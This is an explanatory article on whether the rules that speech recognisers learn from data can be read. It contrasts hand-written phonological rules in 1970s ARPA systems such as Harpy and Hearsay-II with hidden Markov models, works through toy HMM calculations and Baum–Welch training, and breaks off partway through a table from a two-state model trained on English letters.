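# Can the rules a speech recogniser learns from data be read? Hand-written phonology, hidden Markov models and their successors

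## What a Markov speech recogniser learns, and the claim that experts need not know its rules

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into written words. In the 1970s many research groups built recognisers by programming in what linguists knew about a language. Other groups, starting in the same decade, used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models with numerical values learned from recorded speech. These models became the standard method and remained so until neural networks displaced them in the 2010s. All of these systems have to handle which sounds a language has, which sounds can follow which, and how a sound changes with its neighbours. In the hand-programmed systems, a person could read these facts in the program. People disagree about whether anyone can find them in a trained model, and whether it matters if nobody can.

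In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose company sold speech recognisers in the 1980s, contrasted his team's Markov models with "phonetic" systems, in which linguists write explicit rules about sequences of phonemes (roughly, the distinct sounds of a language). His team let its system find these "rules" (his quotation marks) in thousands of hours of transcribed speech, without specifying that English has about forty-four phonemes or which sequences of them are more likely than others. The advantage, he wrote, is that such models develop "subtle probabilistic rules of which human experts are not necessarily aware".

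Those few lines contain three claims that need different evidence. The claim that nobody told the system about phonemes concerns its design, and one would check it by listing what the engineers put in. The claim that the system discovered them concerns the trained model, so one would have to look inside it. The claim about experts compares the trained model with what phonologists know. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Engineers might give a recogniser a complete list of phonemes, and training might still pick up some detail of timing that no textbook records. A recogniser told nothing about phonemes might also rediscover what is already in the textbooks.

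The claim that experts are "not necessarily aware" of the rules is also weaker than it may sound. It leaves open that an expert who looked would find the rule and understand it. It does not imply that nobody needs to know the rules, still less that nobody could. In his account of expert systems (programs built from rules that specialists dictate), Kurzweil observes that people are often unaware of the rules they use, so mach
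-learned rules are not the only ones that experts cannot recite.

Kurzweil's own text complicates the claim about design. The speech was transcribed, so the system received the words. In the preceding paragraph, he describes the Markov models of speech recognition as coding the patterns of sound in each phoneme and the likely orders of phonemes, which presupposes that something in the model stands for each phoneme. The passage's two endnotes cite a tutorial by the engineer Lawrence Rabiner and describe a 1987 product with a ten-thousand-word vocabulary, but they do not explain where the phoneme-like units came from. Recognisers with published designs make better test cases, and people supplied a pronouncing dictionary for some of the best known, including IBM's.

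### Phonemes, phones and rules

A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a language. In English, /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes because replacing /p/ with /b/ turns "pat" into "bat". A phone is a speech sound as someone actually pronounces it, and one phoneme can correspond to several phones.

The middle consonant of "water" is the phoneme /t/, the same one that begins "tea". Most Americans pronounce it in "water" as a tap, a quick flick of the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth, while the /t/ of "tea" fully stops the breath and then releases it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, point out that speakers of many British dialects use an ordinary t where Americans tap. They also reproduce a sentence containing "water" from TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 sentences read by 630 speakers, for which people labelled the phones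 by hand. In that sentence, the middle consonant of "water" is labelled as a tap.

A phonological rule might state that American English /t/ becomes a tap between vowels. This is too broad, because Americans do not tap the /t/ in "attack", which is between vowels but comes before a stressed one. Anyone who can read the rule can find this mistake without recording any speakers, and can fix it by adding that the following vowel must be unstressed.

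Phonologists write their rules more formally than this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Phonology* (2026) gives a rule for English n, which takes on the place of articulation of certain consonants after it, so "in-" plus "possible" becomes "impossible". The lecture lists the triggers as stops, fricatives "and perhaps nasals", but not sounds like w, since "inward" never becomes "imward". It also warns that the features used in such rules are hypotheses about how people represent speech, which nobody can observe directly. A rule can therefore be easy to read even though what it describes may be uncertain. This matters for any test of the claim about experts, because their own list of rules is partly conjecture.

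Kurzweil's team also left out the order of phonemes. Linguists call the constraints on which phones can follow each other phonotactics. For example, no English syllable can begin with zdr. Jurafsky and Martin note that one can represent phonotactics either as a finite-state model, which is a network of permitted steps, or as a language model, which gives each sequence a probability. Either model can capture the constraint on zdr, the first by forbidding the sequence and the second by giving it a very low probability.

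### The model and the recognition formula

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model, or HMM, an observer sees only the outputs that the states produce, not the states themselves. Rabiner and Juang (1986), in *An Introduction to Hidden Markov Models*, compare this to sitting in front of a curtain while someone behind it tosses several coins and calls out heads or tails without saying which coin produced the result.

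As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, define it, an HMM consists of:

- a set of states;
- a starting probability for each state;
- transition probabilities, the chance of moving from each state to each state (including staying put);
- emission probabilities, the chance that a given state produces a given observation.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that the next state depends only on the current state and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. The second assumption makes it hard to represent a rule like the one for "water". A state that stands for /t/ has one set of emission probabilities wherever the /t/ occurs, so it cannot produce a tap when the /t/ falls between vowels and a full stop consonant elsewhere. To distinguish the two, the model needs separate states or some other change to its structure.

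A recogniser uses such models to choose among possible word sequences. Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 lecture on the speech group he led at IBM, gives the formula that the group worked from. Write A for the recorded sound and W for a string of words. The recogniser should pick the W with the highest probability given the sound, P(W|A). By the ordinary rules of probability this equals P(A|W) × P(W) ÷ P(A), and P(A) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out:

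best W = the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

The factor P(A|W), called the acoustic model, scores how well the sound fits the words. The factor P(W), called the language model, scores how likely the words are before any sound arrives. According to Jelinek, both names come from IBM. In the systems he describes, the acoustic model for a sentence is a chain of HMMs, one for each word.

Either factor can compensate for an error in the other. In American speech "writer" and "rider" sound nearly the same, because speakers tap both the /t/ and the /d/. In an invented example, the acoustic model scores "the rider published a novel" slightly above "the writer published a novel", by 10 to 8, but the language model gives the sentence about the writer six times the probability. The products are 10 for the rider and 48 for the writer, so the recogniser correctly prints "writer" even though its acoustic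 model gave the wrong word the higher score. A correct transcript is therefore poor evidence of which regularities the acoustic model has learned, including how Americans pronounce /t/.

The usual measure of a recogniser's performance has the same limitation. Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the water was cold today" and the machine prints "the what are was cold", it has substituted "what" for "water", inserted "are" and omitted "today". That is three errors in five words, or 60%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. It is a good way to compare two recognisers on the same recordings, but it does not show whether an error came from the acoustic model, the language model or the dictionary.

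### A model small enough to read

A toy HMM shows how a regularity can exist in numbers without anyone having stated it. Its observations are the letters "a" and "t", which stand in for sounds. It has two states, each equally likely at the start. From either state, the model stays put with probability 0.3 and switches with probability 0.7. State 1 emits "a" with probability 0.8 and "t" with 0.2. State 2 emits "a" with probability 0.1 and "t" with 0.9.

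One could find the probability of the string "tat" by working out the probability for each of the eight state sequences that could have produced it, from 1-1-1 to 2-2-2, and adding them up. This becomes impractical for longer strings. Rabiner and Juang estimate that it would take about 10 to the power 72 operations for five states and a hundred observations. The forward calculation gets the same answer in about 3,000, because it keeps only one running total per state. Each total is the probability that the model has produced the letters so far and is now in that state. The calculation extends a total by one letter by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in the state, then multiplying by the chance that the state emits that letter.

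| Letter | Running total for state 1 | Running total for state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| a | (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.276 | (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.0205 |
| t | (0.276 × 0.3 + 0.0205 × 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.0194 | (0.276 × 0.7 + 0.0205 × 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.1794 |

The string may end in either state, so its probability is the sum of the last row, 0.1988. For "aaa" the running totals are 0.4 and 0.05, then 0.124 and 0.0295, then 0.0463 and 0.0096, which gives a probability of 0.0558. Under the model, "tat" is about three and a half times as probable as "aaa".

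Some of that gap arises because this model emits "t" 55% of the time over a long run, so strings with more t's tend to be more probable whatever their order. We can isolate the effect of the transitions by keeping the emission probabilities and setting every transition probability to 0.5, which makes each letter an independent draw.

| String | Switching probability 0.7 | Switching probability 0.5 |
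|---|---|---|
| tat | 0.1988 | 0.1361 |
| ata | 0.1663 | 0.1114 |
| att | 0.1302 | 0.1361 |
| tta | 0.1302 | 0.1361 |
| ttt | 0.1233 | 0.1664 |
| aat | 0.0977 | 0.1114 |
| taa | 0.0977 | 0.1114 |
| aaa | 0.0558 | 0.0911 |

With independent letters, the likeliest string is "ttt". With the switching probability at 0.7, the two fully alternating strings become the likeliest and "ttt" falls to fifth. The model therefore favours alternation, although the rule "vowels and consonants alternate" is not written anywhere in it. The preference comes from combining the 0.7 switching probability with one state that mostly emits "a" and another that mostly emits "t". Neither is enough alone; for example, if both states emitted the same letters at the same rates, switching between them would not affect the output.

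### How training sets the numbers

Somebody chose the numbers in the toy example, but a recogniser gets its numbers from a training procedure. The standard procedure for HMMs is Baum–Welch training, also known as the forward-backward algorithm.

The difficulty it solves is that nobody knows the states. If someone had written the correct state beside every letter of the training data, one could simply count. The probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 would be the number of such moves divided by the number of all moves out of state 1. Jurafsky and Martin describe how Baum–Welch gets by without the labels. It starts from a guess at all the probabilities. Using the guess, it works out how likely each state and each move is at every point in the data, and adds these likelihoods up into expected counts, which need not be whole numbers. Then it treats the expected counts as though they were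 real ones and computes new probabilities from them. The new probabilities replace the guess, and the procedure starts over. The update for a transition probability is:

new P(i → j) = expected number of moves from i to j ÷ expected number of moves out of i

In this example, the toy model is trained for one round on the single string "tat", which contains two moves. Under the starting numbers, the expected number of moves from state 1 to state 2 is 0.889, and the expected number of moves out of state 1 is 1.055. The new probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.889 ÷ 1.055, or 0.84, up from 0.7. The probability of moving from state 2 to state 1 rises to 0.94. The emission and starting probabilities are re-estimated in the same way, and the probability of "tat" rises from 0.20 to about 0.59. Because the model has only one string to learn from, it is moving towards alternating almost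 every time.

The procedure uses no phonology and adjusts the model only to make the training data more probable. Rabiner and Juang state that each round is guaranteed either to raise the probability of the data or to leave the model unchanged, in which case the procedure cannot improve it further. The resulting model may not be the best possible one, and no known formula gives the best one directly.

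A designer also settles much of the model before training begins, because the update cannot undo some starting choices. A transition that starts at zero has an expected count of zero, so it stays at zero. Two states that start identical receive identical updates and never separate. Jurafsky and Martin remark that the procedure could in principle learn everything unaided, but that in practice the starting conditions matter a great deal. For speech recognition, they say, people often set the model's structure by hand and train only the emissions and the non-zero transitions. Somebody must also choose the number of states, which Rabiner and Juang count among the hardest parts of the job.

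Zeros in the transition table bear on the claim that nobody told the system anything. A designer who puts a zero there has stated a rule that one state may never directly follow another. Training can also produce zeros. Rabiner and Juang warn that an event that never occurs in the training data gets a probability of zero, which may reflect a shortage of data rather than a fact about speech. Someone who later reads the table can't tell from a zero alone whether it came from the designer, from English or from too little recorded speech.

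### A statement, a number and a description

The word "rule" in Kurzweil's passage covers three very different things. The first is a statement that a person wrote and a program can follow, such as the rule for tapping /t/. The second is a regularity held in numbers, such as the toy model's preference for "tat". The third is a description that somebody later gives of those numbers, such as "this model alternates vowels and consonants".

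A rule can include a probability and still be a statement rather than a number. Kurzweil quotes an example from MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. The rule lists seven conditions, among them that the patient has fungal meningitis and has been to a region where a certain fungus is endemic, and concludes that there is a 50 percent chance that a particular organism is not one of the causes. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can read it. It is a statement because its parts have meanings that its author intended and because the program acts on those parts, so deleting a condition changes the program's conclusions accordingly.

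A description written after training doesn't affect how the recogniser works, even if the description is wrong. Only the full set of the toy model's numbers describes it exactly. "This model alternates vowels and consonants" is a decent description, since it correctly picks out the two most probable strings in the table. But it doesn't show that "ttt" is more than twice as probable as "aaa", and taken strictly, it rules out "tta", which has a probability of 0.13. A table of letter pairs would be more accurate but still slightly wrong. The chance of an "a" after a "t" is 0.56 if the letter before the "t" was "a", and 0.51 if it was another "t", because the earlier letter is a clue to the hidden state.

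A hidden Markov model's parameters can be read correctly and still mislead the reader about its output, as Rabiner and Juang's coin examples illustrate. One model has a single fair coin. Another has two fair coins and a third that decides which to toss, and an observer who sees only the results could not tell the two models apart. Rabiner and Juang then replace the two coins with biased ones, the first landing heads 75% of the time and the second 25%. They call this model distinguishable from the others and say only that the long-run averages agree. In fact its output is statistically identical to theirs, because the choice of coin is a fresh fifty-fifty draw each time, so every toss comes up heads with probability 0.5 whatever came before. No record of tosses, however long, could reveal the bias. Someone who read 0.75 and 0.25 in the model would correctly report two strongly biased coins,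 but that report would predict nothing about the output that "one fair coin" does not.

Still, inspecting a trained model can be informative. Rabiner and Juang trained five-state models on spoken digits without labelling the states, then worked out which stretch of a recording of "six" each state most probably accounted for. The states corresponded "roughly" to the sounds of the word. This supports the claim that phonetic structure emerges from training, but the match is rough. "Six" has four phonemes, while the designers had given the model five states. The first state was usually very brief. The last covered both the stop consonant and the final s, about half the length of the word, and nothing in the model marks the boundary between them. State 5 is therefore better described as the end of the word than as a phoneme. A model whose two states separate vowels from consonants, without anyone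 having labelled them, is a clearer case.

### Four questions for every system

Since "rule" can mean any of these, it helps to ask the same questions about each system. Where in the system is the regularity represented? Can a person read it there? Can they use it to predict what the system will do? How can someone correct the system's errors?

The tapping rule is a line of text that a phonologist can read. From it, the phonologist can predict a tap in "water" and, in the uncorrected version, a wrong one in "attack". Adding a condition to the same line corrects the error.

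The toy HMM does fairly well too. Its tendency to alternate letters depends on the transition and emission probabilities together, and there are few enough of these to take in at a glance. One can predict from them that exchanging the 0.3 and the 0.7, so that the model tends to stay in the same state, should make runs of the same letter more probable. The exchange lowers the probability of "tat" from 0.199 to 0.091 and raises that of "aaa" from 0.056 to 0.144. This test gives much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a state, because it changes the probabilities thought to produce the regularity and the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

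Size alone need not make a model unreadable. If a recogniser had exactly one state for each of Kurzweil's forty-four phonemes, its table of which phoneme follows which would have 1,936 cells. A linguist could get through it in a few days and would recognise most of what was there. Kurzweil offers the likely orders of phonemes as an example of what nobody had to tell the system, but they would be among the easiest things to read from it. This holds only if the states really are phonemes, and the model of "six" shows that they may not be. The emission probabilities are harder to read because they refer to measurements of sound that have no everyday names. Yet Rabiner and Juang rank them as the most important numbers in most applications, and consider the transitions less important for recognising isolated words.

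A trained model differs most from a written rule in how it is corrected, even at toy scale. Suppose the toy gives too little probability to strings like "aaa". An engineer can raise the chance of staying in state 1 by hand, which works immediately but also changes the probability of every other string. Or the engineer can add training strings with repeated a's and run Baum–Welch again, which may overwrite the hand-set number and will shift all the others slightly. If two states are too few, adjusting the existing numbers won't help, and someone has to change the structure. Rabiner and Juang recommend examining what each state has come to cover, partly because this can suggest improvements to the model. The engineer still has to retrain the model and count its errors to find out whether a change has helped.

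## Harpy and other speech systems built on rules written by experts

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, started a five-year project to build computer systems that could understand connected speech. A study committee had set the targets, and *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces them. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers of General American in a quiet room. The system could limit speakers to a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a "highly artificial syntax" and a narrow task. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and take only a few times as long as the speech itself, on a machine executing 100 million instructions per second. The committee gave this "a moderate chance of success".

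Most of the groups relied on grammars, pronouncing dictionaries and rules about how sounds change in context, all written by people. Jelinek, whose IBM group attended the project's meetings without competing, recalls that linguists including Peter Ladefoged, Vicky Fromkin and John Ohala acted as consultants to the groups.

### Rules in separate programs

Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II as a set of independent programs called knowledge sources. One labelled stretches of sound, others proposed syllables and words from those labels, and others checked whether a string of words was grammatical. Each recorded its hypotheses, with credibility ratings, in a shared store called the "blackboard". A new entry could trigger another knowledge source.

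This made the system's workings easy to follow. Erman and colleagues show how it processed a question about a collection of research papers, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Once the system had assembled the last three words, the grammar allowed eight words before them. The system rejected "discuss" and rated the others, giving "by" 80, "about" and "not" 75, and "quote" 70. If it had chosen "quote", an engineer could have used this record to check whether the grammar had excluded "by" or the word had scored badly against the sound. Reddy points out in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that engineers could also remove a knowledge source and measure how much worse the system performed.

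The Hearsay-II programs that worked upwards from the recording proposed only about 75% of the words spoken. On average, they ranked a correct word below three or four of the twenty or so wrong words proposed for the same stretch of speech. The system therefore relied on its grammar for much of the remaining work of identifying the words.

HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", was a travel-planning system from Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts. Its dictionary shows how many pronunciations a modest set of phonological rules can generate. *Speech Understanding Systems*, a progress report by Woods, Bates and colleagues (1976), starts with 507 root words, which regular endings turn into 702 words. Because some words have more than one basic pronunciation, the dictionary has 818 basic pronunciations. Phonological rules expand these to 1,562, and a last set of rules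 brings the total to 1,910. Some rules in that last set describe variant phones of English, but others describe peculiarities of the program that labelled the sounds, so the whole file is only partly a description of English.

BBN's engineers added rules one at a time for recognising sounds. One new rule separated m from n by the way the resonances of the voice move next to the consonant. Because they knew why the rule worked, the engineers expected the same test to separate other consonants made with the lips from their counterparts made at the teeth.

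### Harpy's network

Harpy, the other Carnegie-Mellon system, recognised speech using a single network. A compiler had already combined knowledge of grammar, pronunciation and word boundaries into this network, so Harpy did not run separate programs for them during recognition.

The compiler first turned the grammar into a network of words. A toy grammar printed by Erman and colleagues allows six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us everything", so its network starts at "please" and branches to "help" and "show". The compiler then replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations, with each node labelled as a phone-like sound. Wherever two words could meet, it applied hand-written juncture rules, which rewrite the sounds on either side of a word boundary. For the full 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10 computer.

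*A Case History Computer Exploration Fast Speech Rules* (Moran, 1975) prints a set of such rules that Helene Neu, of a speech laboratory in Santa Barbara, had written for the ARPA groups. One rule weakens an unstressed vowel in a one-syllable word, so "did you" becomes "did yuh". The palatalisation rule applies when a word ends in t or d and the next begins with y and a vowel. It deletes the y and marks the t or d as palatal, which means that the tongue moves back towards the roof of the mouth. A companion rule turns a palatal t into "ch" and a palatal d into "j", so "did yuh" becomes "didja".

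In a network like Harpy's, the compiler would apply such a rule wherever "did" can lead to "you", adding a path for "didja". The rule would also cover "hit you" and "would you", though nobody had mentioned either. Harpy used its rules only to build the network. To recognise speech, it cut the recording into segments and compared them with paths through the network, adding up a score for how well each sound matched. After each segment it dropped every path that had fallen too far behind the best one, a method called beam search, so it typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes. The engineers set the permitted gap by trial and error.

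Parts of Harpy were also learned from data. Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes "semi-automatic" methods for obtaining word pronunciations and templates from training recordings. The templates were stored sound patterns that Harpy compared with incoming speech. Sound changes inside words therefore entered Harpy largely through data, while the juncture rules handled changes between words. Reddy adds that the templates were specific to each speaker.

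A reader could learn how Harpy treated a word boundary from the juncture rule, without examining the 15,000 nodes, as long as the compiler had carried the rules over faithfully. It did not do so completely, because the shortcuts it used to keep the network compact could lose some of the grammar's restrictions. The network might therefore accept a sentence that the written grammar ruled out. Correcting a rule meant changing a line of text and then recompiling the network. Adding new kinds of knowledge was harder, because everything had to take the form of a node that the compiler could replace with a graph.

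### The 1976 test

According to *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the project's steering committee, Harpy got 91% of sentences right with five speakers and a 1,000-word vocabulary. ARPA's target concerned meaning, so a sentence with a wrong word still counted as understood if it led to the right database query. By that measure, Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences.

Erman and colleagues reproduce the final results for four systems, including one from the System Development Corporation (SDC). The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next.

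| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 1,011 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 1,097 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 1,000 | 105 | 76% |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. But the table doesn't rank all four systems fairly, because HWIM had a much freer grammar and no training sentences from its speakers, while Harpy had twenty from each. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were tested on the same task with the same data, and the 9% figure represents just two of 22 sentences.

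Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, give three probable reasons for Harpy's lead. Harpy ran fast enough to keep doubtful paths for longer, so it discarded the right one less often. Its juncture rules were more comprehensive than Hearsay-II's "weak model" of word boundaries. Its builders had also debugged and tuned it far more. The second reason counts in favour of good written rules, but Erman and colleagues present all three as what they "feel", not as results of an experiment that varied one factor at a time.

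Harpy owed much of its accuracy to the restrictions on its task. Its network held only sentences that the grammar allowed, so if a speaker said anything else, Harpy could at best return the nearest permitted sentence. Its accuracy also depended on being tuned to the speaker. Reddy reports a word error rate of 2% on strings of spoken digits. The rate rose to 7% when Harpy used general templates for twenty speakers, ten of them new to the system, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

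### Dragon, and which system was best

The table leaves out Dragon, which James Baker built as a doctoral student at Carnegie-Mellon and first demonstrated in 1974. His thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975), represents the grammar, the words and their pronunciations as one Markov network with transition probabilities. Dragon compared the recording with every path through the network and chose the most probable one, so it never had to decide early on what a particular sound was.

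People still wrote a great deal of knowledge about English into Dragon. The thesis's appendices contain a phonetic dictionary and a set of grammars, although the version of Dragon that Baker tested left out phonological rules. On 102 utterances from five tasks, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words, Dragon got 49% of utterances and 83% of words right. Reddy reports a word error rate of 45% for its predecessor, Hearsay-I, over a range of tasks, so Dragon was a large improvement.

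The exhaustive search was slow. By Baker's formula, recognition took 20.9 times the length of the utterance, plus 0.067 times that length for each state in the network. For Dragon's largest network, which had 2,356 states, that comes to about three minutes for each second of speech. If the formula had held for a network as large as Harpy's, a three-second sentence would have taken over fifty minutes.

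Lowerre designed Harpy after analysing which choices had helped Dragon and Hearsay-I. He kept Dragon's single network and its postponed decisions, but dropped the transition probabilities, which represent the order of sounds in a Markov model, and the guarantee of finding the best path. Harpy therefore performed best in the 1976 test without those probabilities. Lowerre also changed the search, the segmentation and the templates, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities are useless.

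Jelinek nevertheless judged in his 2009 lecture that Dragon was "clearly the best" of the recognisers built in those years, with Harpy the best of those based on templates and hand-written rules. He cites no test scores, but singles out Dragon's use of hidden Markov models, the method his own group was working on and which later prevailed. He also had a personal interest, as IBM had hired both James Baker and his wife Janet, who worked on Dragon with him. ARPA's evaluation at the end of the project was based on measured errors and did not include Dragon. In the available figures, Harpy made far fewer mistakes than Dragon with a far larger vocabulary, though the two were tested on different sentences. Jelinek's verdict makes more sense as a judgement about which design was more promising, and Harpy itself owed a lot to Dragon's design.

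He also called the branching factor a "false measure" of difficulty. Suppose a grammar alternates between points where only one word can come next and points where 99 can. The average is 50 choices, but each two-word stretch has only 99 possibilities, about as many as if there were ten choices at every word. Erman and colleagues admit that in their test grammar, too, most of the choice fell at a few places. Jelinek puts the effective number of choices in the project's grammar at two, but his example sentences are questions about naval ships. Harpy's test sentences were queries about documents, so his figure can't be applied to them.

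### Running written rules through a rule tester

Moran, at the University of Michigan, ran two sets of ARPA fast-speech rules through a program called the Phonological Grammar Tester. The first set was Neu's, and the second was a revision by Neu and Beatrice Oshika. The user typed in rules and the dictionary form of a word, and the program applied the rules in order and printed each change.

The notation caused the first problems. Moran could not always tell whether "C" in the rules meant any sound that isn't a vowel or only a true consonant, which determines whether a rule affects sounds like w and y. A phonologist reading the rules would probably not notice the ambiguity, but the program could not apply them without an exact definition of "C".

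The examples that came with the rules then exposed several small faults, mostly rules that were wrongly or incompletely stated. Two rules that should have helped turn "want to" into "wanna" did not apply across the word boundary. A neighbouring sound in "captain" blocked the rule that turns t into a catch in the throat. In the second set, most of the problems again came from where the rules placed syllable and word boundaries.

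Other faults appeared only when rules ran together. Many speakers insert a brief t in "sense", so that it sounds like "cents", and one of Neu's rules adds such sounds after a nasal consonant. Another rule deletes nasal consonants. If the deletion comes first, the insertion rule no longer applies, so Moran concluded that the deletion had to come later. Both rules are correct, so nobody could have found this fault by reading either one alone.

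More strangely, the rules turned "governor" into "guvmer". They first shortened it to something like "guvner", which is right. This left v next to n, and an assimilation rule then changed the n to an m because v is made with the lips. The same assimilation is right for "soften", which Moran says does end in m in very fast speech. Rules that applied across deleted sounds also brought "sanity clause" close to "Santa Claus". To fix "governor", Moran suggested marking a stronger boundary where a sound had dropped out. That would change how the rules represent words, so deleting or amending one rule would not have been enough.

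Some pronunciations depend on information that a rule about sounds doesn't include. In "John's going to work", "going to" can become "gonna" if John is about to do some work, but not if he is on his way to the office. Other reductions need more than one simple rule. In a lecture on speech recognition, the engineer Joseph Picone gives "jyuge" as a pronunciation of "did you get". The palatalisation rule leaves the opening "di" of "did" in place, so other rules would have to remove it.

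Moran had few transcriptions of real fast speech to compare with, so could not always tell whether an output was wrong. One unsettled case was whether "fedral" was a proper form of "federal". A rule that deletes weak vowels turned "kangaroo" into "kangroo", which seemed unacceptable at first and then more acceptable with use. A small, informal poll suggested that it was fine "if you're an Australian". A reader could predict the program's exact output from the rule, but would need recordings to check whether people speak that way.

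The number of possible derivations limits how thoroughly anyone can check such a set by hand. The revised set had 26 rules, and at least seven of them changed the word "introduction". Most fast-speech rules are optional, meaning a speaker may or may not use them. Seven optional rules can be switched on or off in 128 ways, and 26 in about 67 million. Moran called testing each combination a "staggering" task and suggested that the program follow both branches whenever an optional rule could apply. Another suggestion was to give rules probabilities that depend on speed and formality, as some later systems did.

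Still, the exercise shows why written rules are useful. Moran could trace each fault to a named rule, the order of the rules or a boundary symbol, and removed one rule that duplicated the effect of others. When Neu and Oshika's revisions arrived, many matched corrections Moran had already worked out. People at two laboratories could find the same errors and agree on many of the fixes because both could read the rules.

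### Why BBN changed its method

By 1983 BBN was building a phonetic recogniser based on hidden Markov models. In *Research in Continuous Speech Recognition*, Schwartz, Chow and Makhoul (1983) stated that earlier work with acoustic-phonetic rules, which identify phones from measurements of the sound, had reached average phonetic recognition rates of 60–70%. They estimated that a good speech understanding system would need at least 80%.

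They blamed the way the rules worked together more than the rules themselves. A typical system first divided the speech into vowel-like stretches and noisier or silent ones, for example by the amount of energy at low frequencies. It then applied different rules within each kind of stretch to divide it further and name the sounds. If the first division was wrong, the system applied the wrong rules from then on. For example, if a system made three decisions in a row and each was correct 90% of the time, it would identify only 73% of sounds correctly. An engineer could read each rule, find it reasonable and still have a poor recogniser. Schwartz and colleagues found such errors "quite devastating" in BBN's own system, because the programs that matched words could not score them accurately.

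A Markov recogniser considers all the ways of dividing the speech into phonemes and gives each a score that can be compared with the others. Even if the correct phoneme does not rank first, it remains a candidate, and information from later in the sentence can lead the recogniser to choose it. The second attraction was Baum–Welch training, which for most of the speech needed only a phonetic transcription, without marks showing where each sound began. BBN could therefore use large amounts of speech with relatively little effort.

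Schwartz and colleagues still saw value in phonetic expertise. They thought that rule-based systems used more informative measurements, chosen to separate particular phonemes, whereas Markov models applied the same measurements to every sound. They planned to combine the two approaches. People at BBN still chose the phonemes, labelled 110 utterances (about five minutes of speech) by hand, and suggested useful acoustic features from their experience of reading displays of speech. This knowledge would shape the system's structure, but experts would no longer set the thresholds or decide the rules, and the numbers would come from training.

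## A two-state model that separates vowels from consonants

BBN's engineers chose the phonemes that their Markov models represented. A much smaller model, with two states, can sort the letters of English into vowels and consonants without being given a list of categories. It relies on a regularity that the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted by hand in 1913.

### Markov's count

Markov took the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, leaving out spaces, punctuation and the two Russian signs that have no sound of their own, and classed each letter as a vowel or a consonant. *First Links in the Markov Chain* (Hayes, 2013) reports that he found 8,638 vowels, 11,362 consonants and 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels. If each letter had been independent of the one before, there would have been about 3,731 such pairs, more than three times as many.

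Markov was interested in probability rather than in Russian. A rival, Pavel Nekrasov, had assumed that the law of large numbers, by which averages stabilise as observations accumulate, holds only for independent events, and had based an argument for free will on that assumption. Markov had already proved that the law can hold for dependent events, and the letters in Pushkin's text gave him a real example. Link notes in *Traces of the Mouth* (2006) that Markov did not comment on what the finding meant for language. Link's own explanation is that the mouth cannot combine sounds at random.

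Dividing Markov's counts gives transition probabilities. The next letter is a vowel 13% of the time after a vowel and 66% of the time after a consonant. The states are not hidden, because Markov decided which letters were vowels before he started counting.

Even with the classes given, a chain that looks back only one letter misses how much a letter depends on the one two places before it. Markov calculated how much the number of vowels should vary between stretches of text, compared with independent letters. Using pairs of letters, he got a variance 0.303 times as large; using triples as well, he got 0.195. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, recounted the same 76 stanzas in modern spelling and got 0.303 and 0.199. Including triples lowers the figure mainly because Russian avoids long runs of consonants. Markov's numbers imply that a consonant follows a consonant 34% of the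 time, but that a third consonant follows two others only 13% of the time. Sabatini therefore defined four states, one for each possible pair of preceding letters (vowel–vowel, vowel–consonant and so on), so the exact meaning of each state is known. The text simulated with these states closely reproduced the frequencies of triples.

### Letting the model find the classes

In 1980 R. L. Cave and L. P. Neuwirth published an experiment in which a hidden Markov model had to find the classes for itself. Stamp (2004), in *A Revealing Introduction to Hidden Markov Models*, repeated it and printed all the numbers. The training text was 50,000 characters from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English, reduced to 26 lower-case letters and the space. The model had two states. At the start, each state had a probability between 0.034 and 0.041 of emitting any given symbol, and each transition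 probability was close to one half. Stamp then ran 100 rounds of Baum–Welch training, which produced these transition probabilities:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.256 | 0.744 |
| From state 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |

The emission probabilities of some of the 27 symbols were:

| Symbol | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.13845 | 0.00075 |
| e | 0.21404 | 0.00000 |
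| i | 0.12275 | 0.00000 |
| o | 0.13156 | 0.00000 |
| u | 0.04508 | 0.00000 |
| space | 0.33211 | 0.01298 |
| t | 0.01102 | 0.14392 |
| n | 0.00000 | 0.11461 |
| s | 0.00000 | 0.11042 |
| h | 0.00066 | 0.07278 |
| y | 0.00019 | 0.02587 |

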